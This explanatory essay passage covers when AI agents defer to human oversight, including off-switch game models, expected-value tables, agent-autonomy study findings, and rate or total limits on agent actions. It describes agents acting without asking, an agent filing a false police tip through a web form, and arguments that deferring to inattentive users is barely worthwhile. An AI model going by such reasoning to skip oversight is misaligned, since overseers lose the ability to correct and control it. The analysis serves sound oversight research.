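The formula leaves out the harm done when a person wrongly refuses a good action. Its least reliable number is usually the chance that the action is unwanted, because the agent may have to estimate it. If the real chance is 1 percent but the agent estimates 0.01 percent, the $10,000 deletion seems to justify only 90 cents of attention, and the agent doesn't ask. For the largest losses, it is safer for people to require in advance that the agent always ask, even when it is confident that the action is wanted.

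### The off-switch game

An agent that can ask a person for approval still needs a reason to accept the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

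Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. A perfect judge would approve it only in the good case:

| | Good action (60%) | Bad action (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defer to a perfect judge** | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 because the person blocks the action if it is bad and allows it if it is good. The robot wants what the person wants, so it has a reason to defer even without an instinct for obedience. If the person refuses, the robot learns that the action was bad and avoids it. However confident the robot is, it does better by asking, as long as it has some doubt and the person's judgment is perfect.

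The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in both the good and the bad case, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 40 percent, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot does better by deferring only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be on its own.

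Overconfidence then becomes a serious problem. A robot that believes the action has a 99 percent chance of being good would defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. If the action actually has only a 60 percent chance of being good and the person errs 5 percent of the time, deferring would be worth 5.5 on average, but the robot acts anyway and gets an average of 2.

An AI system is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates the general point that a system has less reason to defer if it is very sure what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

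Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mainly on decisions that matter little. If a person approves every good action but blocks only 13.6 percent of the bad ones, deferring to them is worth about 2.5 points, barely more than the 2 points from acting at once. Deferring becomes the worse choice if the interruption reduces that value by more than about half a point. An agent built to do what is best for inattentive users might correctly conclude that asking them is hardly worthwhile.

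*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions other assumptions. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Neth points out that the assistant might misunderstand her answer. In this case, a chance of misunderstanding above about 1.2 percent makes booking at once the better choice. He adds that a system that gives special weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to learn more, because new evidence can mislead.

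The person may also know less than the system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. The wrong code crashes the old system but does little harm on the new one. The average result is worth 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, and 1.75 if it runs code for the old system immediately and asks only about code for the new one.

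The practical remedy in that example is to let the assistant explain what kind of code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make the decision. But in some versions of the game, partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing only a limited message, lead the assistant to defer less often.

These theoretical models describe ideal decision-makers. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the rules those decision-makers follow. The theoretical models still help explain what developers should want, which is an agent with a realistic view of its own reliability and an overseer who gives useful answers. Tests are needed to show whether real agents ask when they should.

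### Do agents ask?

Agents stop to ask questions, and they do so more often when the work is hard. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches about a third of the time and asked for approval before acting about a tenth of the time.

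An agent that asks when a task is difficult seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. But most of these questions were about how to do the work, and the figures do not show how often the agent should have asked and didn't, as happened with the false police tip. Anthropic attributes most of Claude's unintended actions to persistence, which suggests that an agent's drive to finish a task can outweigh its tendency to ask.

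A fair test would need to mix complete tasks with tasks from which researchers have removed a necessary fact. Researchers could then count both the necessary questions an agent failed to ask and the unnecessary ones it asked, since an agent can easily improve one count at the expense of the other.

### Gaps, small steps and competition

The most common objection to setting limits in advance is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The instructions behind the false police tip, for example, left out web forms. A list of permitted actions handles this problem better than a list of forbidden ones, because any action nobody thought of stays forbidden. With such a list, the agent would have needed permission to send any form to an outside website. It would also have been less useful, and somebody would have had to add permissions for each new kind of task. For a general-purpose agent,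 the list could grow until it permits nearly everything.

Steps that are each harmless can also add up to harm. American stock market rules measure price changes in two ways, and only one detects this kind of gradual change. The band for a single stock moves with its average price over the previous five minutes. A stock that loses 1 percent every five minutes never reaches the edge of a 5 percent band, although it falls by more than 11 percent in an hour. The market-wide breaker compares the index with the previous day's close, so a slow fall can trigger it as well as a sudden one.

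Agents need limits on both the rate and the total of their actions. A rule against deleting more than 20 files a minute stops a sudden mistake, while a rule against deleting more than 5 percent of what existed on Monday stops a gradual one. Totals work well for files and money but less well when the risk depends on what the actions mean. An agent could send a supplier ten polite emails that together commit the company to a contract, and no simple count would detect it.

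The hardest objection to answer is that competition gives developers a reason to loosen the limits. Tallinn and Ngo expect that systems able to act without consulting people will have a speed advantage over closely supervised rivals, as has already happened to a limited extent in high-frequency trading. In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a system less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to defer to people but reduces the value it produces, and the loss is greater when the system has more actions to choose from. A developer of general-purpose agents therefore has more to gain from loosening the limits than a developer of narrow systems.

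Some limits save a company money by preventing expensive accidents, such as the loss of its order database. But a company may also loosen its limits for years without an accident, and competitors who notice the savings may be tempted to do the same. American stock exchanges avoid this problem because market-wide circuit breakers halt trading on all of them at once, so none can win business by staying open during a crash. AI developers and the companies that use their agents have no comparable rule, so each decides for itself how much speed to give up.
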